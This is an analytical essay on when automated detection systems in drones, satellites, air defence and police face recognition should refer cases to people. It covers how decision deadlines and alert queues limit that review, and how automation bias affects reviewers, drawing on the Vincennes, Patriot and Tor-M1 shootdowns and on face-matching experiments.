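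The scores need to be well calibrated only near the thresholds. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes, if the software acts above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A threshold of 0.99 is hard to verify, because a tester needs about 300 actions without an error to be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 1 in 100 of the software's actions are wrong. There is less evidence for checking the lower threshold, because nobody learns what a discarded tile really contained.

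### Things the software has never seen

Chow's rule refers a case to a person when the software finds two familiar answers about equally likely. But the software may classify an unfamiliar object wrongly with high confidence. One of the hard images in *CloudScout* was completely covered by fog, which the network had not been trained on. The network gave the image a 1 per cent probability of being cloudy, so a referral rule based on this score would not have sent it to a person.

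Software can also estimate how much a new image differs from its training data and refer unusual images to a person. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses such a score to look for algae, sediment and oil at sea. The software cuts each image into small patches and drops those that are mostly land or cloud. A neural network reduces each remaining patch to 16 numbers, and a statistical model measures how far those numbers are from the values typical of normal sea, so nobody has to supply examples of every possible anomaly.

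The method needs little enough computation to run on a small satellite. On hardware like Φsat-2's, the neural network took about 17 milliseconds per patch and the comparison with normal sea took about 0.03 milliseconds. A full image has 16,384 patches, so if all of them were sea, the network would need between four and five minutes and the comparison about half a second. A drone whose detector already reduces pictures to numbers in this way could probably check for unfamiliar scenes with little extra computation.

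The first results in orbit were much worse. No images from Φsat-2's camera existed before launch, so the team had trained the software on images simulated from Sentinel-2 data. In a test in the mission's software environment, the software got almost the same scores as in a reference run on the ground. But on real images it marked large areas of normal sea as anomalous and mostly labelled them sediment. The real images were more detailed than the simulated ones and had a different brightness scale.

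The score was correct in the sense that the images were unlike the training data, but it did not show whether the sea or the camera was unusual. If every high score had produced a referral, the operator would have received most of the ocean images. Szywala and colleagues conclude that testers should check separately whether the software runs as designed and whether its detections mean something, since the first is no evidence of the second.

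The team then retrained the software on 16 real images and tested it on eight others. It found 89 per cent of the anomalous patches with no false alarms, but the team had not yet uploaded the new version to the satellite. They advise caution because the images were so few. They also left ambiguous areas, such as the blurred edge of a sediment plume, out of the scoring for this step. That is reasonable when experts cannot agree on the right answer, but a person's judgement would be most useful in those areas, so the test provides little evidence of how well the software would choose cases to refer.

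On simulated images of oil spills, the software found less than 3 per cent of the oily patches, partly because the camera lacks the infrared bands that help oil stand out. The team left oil out of the retrained version. Anyone who receives the software's reports needs to know that a finding of no anomalies does not rule out oil.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.99 assumed a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that the reviewer overlooks 20 per cent of real boats and wrongly sends out a vessel for 2 per cent of empty tiles. If the other penalties stay the same, these errors add an average of 2 points to the penalty for each referral, whatever the probability that the tile shows a boat. The total rises from 1 point to 3, so the software should discard everything below 0.3 and act on everything above 0.97. It would now discard a tile with a 25 per cent chance of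 showing a boat, which it would previously have referred.

This is the cheapest arrangement if the reviewers' errors can't be reduced, but they often can. Better training or a wider picture may reduce the errors for less than the errors cost. An organisation that follows the formula without asking why its reviewers do badly will hand more decisions to the software and give the reviewers less practice. Reviewers often see a crop from the same camera, so they may also make the same mistakes as the software. Referral then helps even less than their overall error rate suggests.

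Reviewers are better at some cases than at others, which a single error rate does not show. In a method called learning to defer, developers train the software to estimate when asking a person is worthwhile, and sometimes whom to ask, using past cases for which they know both the right answer and what a person decided. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes an experiment with everyday photographs that real people had labelled. The experimenters sorted the labels into three groups and treated each group as an expert, adding errors so that each was reliable on only four of the ten kinds of object. They degraded the photographs so that the software would need help, and penalised it for an expert's mistakes and, by a small fixed amount, for each request. The algorithm learned to send photographs to the more suitable experts, and the experts it consulted were substantially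 more accurate than those consulted by the methods it was compared with.

One of the ten kinds of object had no knowledgeable expert. A coastguard could have the same problem with a vessel that nobody on duty has ever seen, and choosing better whom to ask would not solve it.

For a drone, the main difficulty is getting the training data. The coastguard would need human decisions and the correct answers for all sorts of tiles, including ones that the software normally discards. Software trained only on past referrals would learn nothing about how people handle other tiles. Reviewers also change as they gain experience or tire, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines. The same few people also have to handle all the referrals, a problem that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) discusses under the term "congested experts".

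### Satellites that choose what to look at

In July 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested software that let a satellite choose where to point its camera. According to NASA, the whole process took less than 90 seconds "without any human involvement". The satellite was CogniSAT-6, a commercial one about 500 kilometres up. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, describe the steps:

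1. The satellite tilts its camera forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs ground that it will reach in 60 to 90 seconds.
2. While the satellite swings back, a neural network marks the clouds in that picture.
3. The software measures the cloud across the satellite's path and picks the strip with the least.
4. It looks up the right viewing angle in a table that people computed on the ground, and the satellite takes its main picture.

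No person takes part in the decision during that minute and a half, but people had already decided what a good picture is and which angles the satellite could use. A mistake results in one cloudy photograph, so it is hard to object to leaving the choice to the software. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) also mentions events such as volcanic eruptions as possible targets, for which a wrong choice could mean missing an event that will not be repeated.

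Flight tests revealed errors that accurate cloud detection would not have prevented. The Earth's rotation can move the ground by almost 42 kilometres in 90 seconds, so without a correction the satellite would have assessed one place and photographed another. At the steepest angle, the camera's colour bands also failed to line up, and the team switched to a single band.

Chien and colleagues contrast looking ahead with taking a picture and rejecting it if it is bad. Looking ahead saves more time and energy because the satellite never takes the bad picture. It also makes the software's choices harder to check, because a satellite that turns away from a place has no proper image of it to store, sample or send down later. The only direct check is to ignore the software on some passes and photograph what it would have skipped. The forward-looking picture gives some indication if somebody keeps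 it, but it is oblique and less detailed.

Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, used the same satellite to watch ships. The satellite photographs a port or anchorage twice, typically two or three days apart. On the first pass, it reports every ship it detects. On the second, the software tries to match ships with those from the first pass by position and size, and reports only those without a match, since ships that have not moved are of no interest for this purpose. This reduces the data to be sent from gigabytes to a few bytes, which can reach the ground within minutes.

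Before the matching, the software removes vessels shorter than 60 metres, which would include most fishing boats and any dinghy. Each pixel covers about 5 metres, so a 60-metre ship is 12 pixels long and a 10-metre boat only two. That is a technical reason for some minimum length, but the exact length is a setting, and whoever chooses it decides which vessels the system monitors.

Castro Traba and colleagues tested the software on ten pairs of images, three of which the satellite processed in orbit. More than 80 per cent of the software's matches were valid in all but one pair, and it found more than 80 per cent of the matches it should have found. But they count a match as valid even if the two ships are different, provided that the ships are similar in size and position. This is a fair test of the matching, because the software has no information about identity, but the result is less reassuring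 for a customs officer. If one tanker leaves an anchorage and a similar one takes its place, the software may match the two and report neither on the second pass.

For one pair of images, from Port Said in February 2026, the satellite's estimate of where it was pointing was poor. The software therefore miscalculated the area common to both images and at first found no correct matches. The published figures for that pair come from a run without the common-area filter. An operator who received only the short message would have had no image in which to notice the problem.

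Castro Traba and colleagues propose that an unmatched ship should eventually trigger a third photograph without instruction from the ground. An error in position would then also affect where the satellite points its camera next.

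## The time a person needs and the time the system leaves

Referring an uncertain case to a person achieves nothing if the answer comes too late to change what happens. The delay includes the person's thinking time and several other steps before and after the judgement.

### A time budget

The budget runs from the moment the sensor takes its measurement to the last moment at which an answer can still change the action. Suppose the patrol drone photographs a small boat as it flies past and can turn back for a closer look only if it starts turning within 60 seconds. (The figures are invented.)

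| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard software detects the boat and crops the picture | 4 | 56 |
| The radio link carries the alert to shore | 16 | 40 |
| The operator's reply travels back | 3 | 37 |
| The drone checks the order and adjusts its route | 7 | 30 |

The remaining 30 seconds have to cover both the alert's wait in the queue and the operator's judgement. If the operator spends the first 20 finishing another alert, 10 are left for this one.

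The deadline often depends on the design. A drone that circles until someone replies has a much later deadline but uses more fuel. For a missile, the deadline may come after launch if the operator can still abort the strike.

### Approval, veto and prior authorisation

If the drone needs approval, every step in the table must be finished before the deadline, or the drone flies on and loses the chance to look.

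A veto window is the time in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. Understanding the case takes the operator just as long as it would if the action needed approval, and the order to stop travels over the same link. If time runs out, the action goes ahead, whereas a system that requires approval would not act.

With prior authorisation, a commander approves a class of actions within stated limits before the system is activated, so the human judgement takes up none of the time available during operation. The commander may have days to think, but has to judge situations that have not happened yet.

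The American Patriot air defence system offers two of these arrangements. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire unless an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator who does nothing therefore prevents an engagement in the first mode and allows it in the second, even if the crew, the radar and the approaching object are the same.

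Operators are busy and links fail, so requests often go unanswered, and somebody has to decide what the system will do then. One way is to weigh the consequences as in the earlier referral example, where software without a reviewer should act only when it is more than about 91 per cent sure. The same threshold would apply when a reviewer hasn't answered by the deadline. A search drone that turns back without approval wastes only a little fuel, so it could reasonably go and look if nobody answers, but a weapon that acted by default could kill someone. A system could also hold position or pass the request to a second operator.

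People do not always know which default they have set. After a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft in March 2003, units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing, but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the launchers fired, destroying an American F-18 and killing its pilot. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

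Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, describe a different failure in the shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020. By the Iranian account, the operator of a short-range Tor-M1 system mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to contact superiors for authorisation, but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. The operator had about ten seconds to decide, and fired. If the operator needed that authorisation, the lack of a reply should have ruled out a launch.

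### One operator and a queue

Suppose that alerts reach one operator at random moments and that each takes 20 seconds to judge on average, so the operator can handle at most 180 an hour. If A alerts arrive per hour, the standard formula for such a queue gives the mean time from an alert's arrival to the decision:

mean time = 1 / (180 − A) hours

At 120 alerts an hour, this is 60 seconds, made up of 40 seconds of waiting and 20 of judging. At 170 it is six minutes, although the operator judges each alert as quickly as before. Above 180, the backlog grows for as long as alerts keep arriving at that rate.

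The share of alerts still undecided after t seconds is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean decision time in seconds. If the mean is 60 seconds and the window is 30 seconds, e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, of alerts are still undecided when the window closes.

| Alerts per hour | Operators | Average judging time | Mean time to a decision | Share that miss a 30-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 20 s | 30 s | 37% |
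| 120 | 1 | 20 s | 60 s | 61% |
| 170 | 1 | 20 s | 6 min | 92% |
| 120 | 2 | 20 s | 23 s | 27% |
| 170 | 2 | 20 s | 26 s | 32% |
| 120 | 1 | 10 s | 15 s | 14% |

At 120 alerts an hour, a single operator is idle for a third of the time but still decides too late on 61 per cent of alerts. Alerts arrive at random and bunch together, and the operator can't use a quiet ten minutes to work ahead. If the drone needs approval to turn back, it misses its chance in those cases, and if the operator has only a veto, the drone acts before the operator has decided.

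The model makes several assumptions:

- Alerts arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Judging times follow an exponential distribution, with many quick decisions and a few long ones.
- The operators take alerts in order of arrival, never leave their desks and neither tire nor hurry.
- No alert drops out of the queue, and the queue has been running long enough to settle.

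The second assumption makes the results look somewhat worse. Under it, 22 per cent of alerts would miss the window even if none had to wait. If every judgement took exactly 20 seconds, the mean time at 120 alerts an hour would fall to 40 seconds, but 53 per cent would still be late. The last assumption matters most at 170 an hour, because a queue that starts empty would take hours to reach the six-minute average. But real alerts can make the queue longer than the model predicts, as when a fishing fleet leaves port and thirty boats may appear within a few minutes.

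A second operator sharing the queue cuts the mean time at 170 alerts an hour from six minutes to 26 seconds. Halving the number of alerts also shortens it. But the best figures in the table come from making one operator judge twice as fast. This costs little and may well produce worse decisions, yet a contract that specifies only response times would encourage it.

The detection threshold also affects the queue. In the earlier example, one threshold found 18 of 20 boats with 100 false alarms per flight, and a lower one found 19 with 300. If the flight lasts two hours, the lower threshold raises the load from 59 alerts an hour to about 160, and the mean time to a decision from half a minute to about three minutes. Unless someone adds staff, lowering the threshold to find one more boat delays decisions about all the others.

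### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) includes reviews by two senior officers that cover the timing in unusual detail.

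General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, put the time from first detection to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds. Captain Rogers learned of a possible air threat about four minutes before the decision. In Crist's view, Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, when the aircraft had come within about ten miles.

Part of this pressure came from geography. The airliner had taken off from a nearby airfield that the Iranian military also used, and it was approaching at five or six miles a minute. The long-range radar of the ship's Aegis combat system normally gives a crew extra time, but it could not at that distance. The rest of the pressure came from the captain's workload. He was fighting a group of small boats with one of his two guns out of action, and he kept his display on the boats, so the aircraft in effect had to wait for his attention. He used "command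 by negation", which means subordinates proceed unless the commander objects, and he depended on what his air warfare officer told him.

About 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, a crew member began to report that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing. The air warfare officer passed the report on without checking it. Crist noted that a quick look at the officer's console would have shown the altitude increasing. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time.

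Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one item would have settled the question, because uncertainties remained and time was short. Both reviewers judged that the captain had acted reasonably on what he knew.

Even so, the crew had time for the most useful check, a glance at a console, which takes a second or two. A longer window might not have saved the airliner, because several of the crew had been convinced since early in the flight that it was an F-14. The crew of the frigate *Sides*, also in the strait, had the same radar data, according to Bode and Watts. Its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The comparison is imperfect, since the *Sides* was not in the gunfight, but it suggests that the shortage of time does not fully explain the shootdown.

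Crowe recommended redesigning the displays to separate crucial information from the rest, and looking into a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Such changes let a commander do more before the deadline, though they do not extend it.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

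The Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen indicated that it was heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

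It would be unfair to blame them for not waiting, since a real missile would have hit them while they did. But people had made that minute less useful well before it began:

- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq.
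- The crew's training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave little attention to false alarms.

The American Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the wider campaign. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for these conditions. It recommended giving operators more control.

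After the shootdowns, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from an Air Force authority before each engagement. Bode and Watts, citing Hawley, report that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. The automatic mode, however, had been too fast for skies full of friendly aircraft. Hawley's main complaint about the design is that this mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement under way.

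A longer window would not have solved the staffing problem either. An American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The queue model does not cover this situation because it assumes a steady flow of work. An operator who receives almost no alerts may still be slow to answer an important one.

### Where speed does rule out a person

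Military planners often argue that modern weapons are too fast for human decisions, and for some incoming missiles this is true. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of six to seven minutes for one of the Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews faced and three to four for another. Detection, calculation and the interceptor's flight all take up part of that time. Hawley considers the engagement process too complex and too short for a person to take part directly.

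There is less time to decide at close range. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and comes over the horizon 30 kilometres away reaches the ship in 100 seconds. A commander may have time to approve an interceptor that meets it far from the ship. If the last defence is a gun that opens fire at 1.5 kilometres, the missile is then five seconds away, and waiting for approval would probably mean losing the ship.

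Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and found that several short-range ones, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, have a reported response time of around six seconds. They doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target and call off the attack in that time, and they conclude that human control has become effectively meaningless in some situations. Their case studies cover well-known accidents, so they cannot show how often operators stop a wrong launch.

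The six-second figure is the time between detection and engagement in automatic mode, so it measures how fast the system can fire rather than how soon it has to. The difference is irrelevant against a missile five seconds away. But an aircraft 20 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, takes 80 seconds to arrive. If the system fires after six seconds, people lose most of the time they could have used to identify the aircraft.

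Where nobody can judge each target, a person still decides when to switch on the automatic mode, and may have hours to do so.

### Where the hurry is a choice

In much military targeting, no incoming missile limits the time for a decision. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on software called Lavender, which, according to unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of the officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and handling dozens a day. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure has not been confirmed.

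If the account is accurate, the speed of war does not explain why the reviews took only 20 seconds each. Sixty such reviews take 20 minutes. At ten minutes each, they would take ten hours, at most a day's work for two people. A strike may have to wait until someone locates the target, and the opportunity can pass quickly. But reviewers can decide whether the person is a combatant days earlier, when nothing forces them to hurry.

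The press has reported that the American military used AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran. No confirmed review times are public, and the reports do not establish whether reviewers had seconds or hours for each target.

A commander can use the time saved by faster analysis to strike sooner, approve more targets or look longer at each one. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* introduces a study by Arthur Holland Michel, who reports estimates that software could cut some targeting work from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. The ICRC notes that slowing down, which armed forces call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, and it wants designers and commanders to preserve time for deliberation. Speed can also protect civilians, because a moving target may reach a crowded street before the review is over. That risk justifies hurrying some reviews,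 but not planning for all of them to take 20 seconds.

One way to tell a real deadline from a chosen one is to ask what would happen if the operator took ten times as long. An incoming missile would sink the ship. In the coastguard's queue, alerts would pile up until someone hired more operators or raised the threshold. With a list of suspected militants, the army would approve fewer strikes per day, which may be a military disadvantage, but one a commander can weigh.

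Legislators could also set a minimum decision time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. Such a rule would prohibit systems that leave a person no time, but the Tor-M1 operator over Tehran had ten seconds and the Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute. The rule's effect would also depend on when the five seconds start. If they start when an alert joins the queue, an operator who receives 120 alerts an hour will on average not reach it until 35 seconds after the legal minimum has run out.

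## Whether people catch the machine's errors when they review alerts

An operator with plenty of time can still accept a wrong alert. How often that happens depends partly on the operator and partly on how many wrong alerts the software sends.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a street camera scans 100,000 faces, ten of which belong to people on the watchlist. The software detects 90 per cent of those ten and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of everyone else, the most that British Transport Police policy normally allows. The operator receives nine true alerts and about 100 false ones. If the operator accepts 95 per cent of the true alerts and 20 per cent of the false ones, the accepted alerts include between eight and nine true ones and about 20 false ones, so about 70 per cent of them are wrong.

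This operator did rather well, removing 80 false alerts and losing an average of 0.5 true ones. The result is still poor because there were eleven false alerts for every true one before the review.

An operator could improve on it by becoming more sensitive (better at telling true matches from false ones) or by demanding a closer resemblance. Psychologists call an operator's own threshold for accepting a match the criterion. In the table, the first four operators are equally sensitive and differ only in their criterion. (The figures assume the same bell curves as Douer and Meyer's model.)

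| Operator | True alerts accepted, of 9 | False alerts accepted, of 100 | Share of accepted alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very willing to accept | 8.9 | 44 | 83% |
| As in the example | 8.6 | 20 | 70% |
| Stricter | 7.2 | 5 | 41% |
| Very strict | 5.1 | 1 | 16% |
| More sensitive | 8.6 | 5 | 37% |

The very strict operator rarely sends an officer to the wrong person but misses nearly half of the wanted people the system detects. Only the operator who is better at telling true alerts from false ones accepts fewer false alerts without losing true ones. Telling operators to be more careful probably makes them stricter without making them better at telling the two apart.

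### London's figures in 2019 and 2025

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trial deployments and published their count in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. Four of the people flagged in the accepted alerts disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Eight of those stopped were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not, so 64 per cent of the stops were mistaken.

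The count also shows roughly how often the reviewing officers accepted a false alert. If all 16 rejected alerts were false and the four people who disappeared were all on the watchlist, officers accepted 14 of 30 false alerts, or 47 per cent. Any other assumption gives a higher figure. The officers were therefore much less discriminating than the operator in the example. Nobody checked who the people in the rejected alerts were, so the count can't show how many wanted people the officers let go.

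The software has improved greatly since then. According to the Metropolitan Police's own annual report, its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised about 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, compared with one per 1,000 in the example. Eight of the ten involved Black people, which is troubling, though ten cases are too few to estimate a rate. The count also includes only alerts that somebody found to be false.

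With software this accurate, a reviewer can reject more true alerts than false ones. If the operator from the example reviewed those 2,000 alerts, the operator would catch eight of the ten false ones but also reject about 100 true ones. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to stop an innocent person than to miss a wanted one. The force could miss fewer wanted people by letting officers follow up doubtful matches discreetly. However, a stop like Shaun Thompson's is harmful even if such stops are rare.

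False alerts would also be so rare, about one in 200, that an operator could easily stop expecting them. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people compared pairs of photographs. Participants missed 25 per cent of the mismatches when half of the pairs showed two different people, and nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth did.

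### How the machine's answer sways a reviewer

An operator who receives a face-recognition alert already knows that the software has matched the two faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of such knowledge on 376 paid volunteers and included 343 of them in the analysis. The volunteers looked at 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit, and rated how certain they were that each pair showed the same person or different people. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair with one label and half saw it with the other, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

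| Label | Accepted pairs of the same person | Accepted pairs of different people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The volunteers' sensitivity was about the same in all three conditions, which suggests that the labels did not distract them from the faces. Their criterion changed, and they needed less resemblance to accept a pair labelled "same person". The supposed source of the label made no difference, even though volunteers had said they distrusted other people's judgement more than a computer's.

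Howard and his co-authors describe the change as a full step on their seven-point scale, but this applies only to doubtful answers near the middle. On average, ratings moved by 0.39 of a step. Even a modest change matters when most alerts are false. At the volunteers' rates, an operator who reviewed the street camera's alerts without a label would accept 19 of the 100 false ones and 6.3 of the nine true ones. The label "same person" would raise those figures to 25 and 6.5, adding six false matches to innocent people but only 0.2 correct matches.

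The machine's label influences people more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this with faces partly covered by masks, in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*.

People's beliefs about the software also affect their criterion. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 participants the answers of a face-matching system that was right about 93 per cent of the time. They described it as 95 per cent accurate in some blocks and 70 per cent accurate in others. When participants believed the lower figure, their odds of answering correctly were about 1.4 times as high on pairs the software had got wrong, but about 17 per cent lower on pairs it had got right. A warning about errors can therefore help people catch them but also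 make them reject correct answers. When the software is accurate, the second effect applies to far more cases.

### Pressure, knowledge and effort

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has proposed an answer, and that time pressure can make this worse. Hua, Hancock and Carragher tested part of that argument in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated system they knew was 92.3 per cent accurate, and then gave a final answer.

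The system's help raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. Participants changed their answers more often after two seconds of viewing than after ten (17.7 per cent of the time against 14.8), partly because their first answers after two seconds were less accurate and so differed from the system's more often. On the pairs that the system got wrong, its answer reduced accuracy relative to participants' first answers by 44 per cent after two seconds and 31 per cent after ten. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, but with only two system errors per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

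Participants would have done better by copying the system's answer every time. They gave about 2,100 wrong final answers, and at least 1,300 of these were on pairs that the system had got right. Most of the errors therefore came from trusting the system too little, although accepting its wrong answers also caused some. An organisation that worries only about automation bias would miss the larger problem in this experiment. But Hua and her co-authors chose the system's errors from the pairs that were hardest for a real face-matching network, and people may be better at catching errors that look absurd to them.

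In the largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds, and cloud or other obstacles hid some of the aircraft's features. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively trained and tested or still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

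Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it would have disagreed with their first answer about half the time. If few people abandoned an answer that the advice supported, participants gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. That is a good deal of deference to random advice, though participants had no way of knowing it was random.

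Deference to the AI also varied with people's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent at the top of the scale. They interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. That may be right, but the measure counts changes to right and wrong answers alike, so a higher figure need not mean more bias. The estimate for the top of the scale is less certain because few participants were near it.

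A short course on AI could leave operators at the peak of this curve. Practice at the task itself looks more promising, because people who identified every aircraft correctly in the practice rounds changed their answers less often than people who got them all wrong. But this is only a correlation, and the people who did well may have been better at the task before they practised.

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI.

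Nearly all these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four negative studies tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, while several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about. This is a good reason not to apply the laboratory percentages directly to a control room. Job experience does not always help, however. According to Mueller and her co-authors, passport officers in one study were no better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, although specially trained forensic examiners do much better.

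### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, software connected to the cameras at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, classified a 16-year-old student's empty crisp packet as a gun. Omnilert, which supplied the software, said its reviewers verified the image and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team decided there was no gun and cancelled the alert.

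The school's principal had received the alert but did not know it had been cancelled. She contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police. Armed officers arrived, ordered the student to his knees, handcuffed and searched him, and found the packet.

In this case, Omnilert's reviewers made the same mistake as the software. The safety team caught it and had the information and authority to reject the alert, but could not change the outcome because the alert and its cancellation had not reached the same people.

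Omnilert said afterwards that the process had worked as intended. If a gun is real, telling the principal before anyone has completed a review could save lives by gaining a few seconds. But a system that sends unreviewed alerts has to send cancellations to the same people just as quickly.

### Answering first

Having reviewers give their own answer before they see the machine's reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research on people summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that audit software. The machine's answer cannot influence the reviewer's first answer, and a reviewer who has already committed to a view can treat it as a second opinion.

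This is difficult to apply to alerts, because an alert itself reveals what the software found. To hide that, the software would have to mix the pairs it had matched with pairs it had not. If it added one unmatched pair for each alert, an operator who had handled 60 alerts an hour would have 120 pairs to judge, which doubles the average time to a decision in the earlier queue example. A patrol drone could more easily send the picture first and hold back the label "boat" until the operator had judged it, though the operator would still know that the software had detected something.

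The face-matching experiments also suggest that answering before seeing the system's answer offers limited protection. On the pairs the system got wrong, Hua's participants replaced a correct first answer with the system's wrong one 138 times out of 774. They did so in a third of the cases where they had called their first answer a guess, but in 7 per cent of those where they had been definite. Everyone in the experiment answered first, so the results can't show whether doing so prevented other errors. Participants also couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, whereas an operator reviewing an alert usually can.

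In a study by Mueller and her co-authors, participants judged each pair alone before seeing the system's answer, and 90 per cent of the pairs were matches. Those who received only the word "match" or "mismatch" soon became more inclined to answer "match", even before seeing the system's answer for that pair. Asking operators to answer first can therefore hide the system's answer to the current case, but they still remember its answers to earlier ones.

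An organisation could also keep the operator's first answer unchanged and combine it with the software's score by a fixed rule. Hua and her co-authors cite studies in which such combinations of independent judgements were more accurate than the person or the machine alone. This may be the better way to use both, but the operator then only contributes evidence to a decision made by rule, so someone must still have the authority to overrule the result.

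### A second reviewer

European law requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, with exceptions. In the street-camera example, suppose each of two operators accepts 95 per cent of true alerts and 20 per cent of false ones, and officers act only if both accept. If the operators' errors are independent, both accept 4 of the 100 false alerts and 8.1 of the nine true ones. The share of accepted alerts that are wrong falls from 70 per cent with one operator to 33 per cent with two.

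But the same false alerts are likely to mislead both operators, because some strangers look alike. If the second operator accepts half of the 20 false alerts that misled the first, ten get through and 55 per cent of the accepted alerts are wrong. If the second operator always agrees with the first, nothing improves. Howard and his co-authors cite work by Dowsett and colleagues in which pairs of people matching faces together did no better than the better member of the pair, or did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

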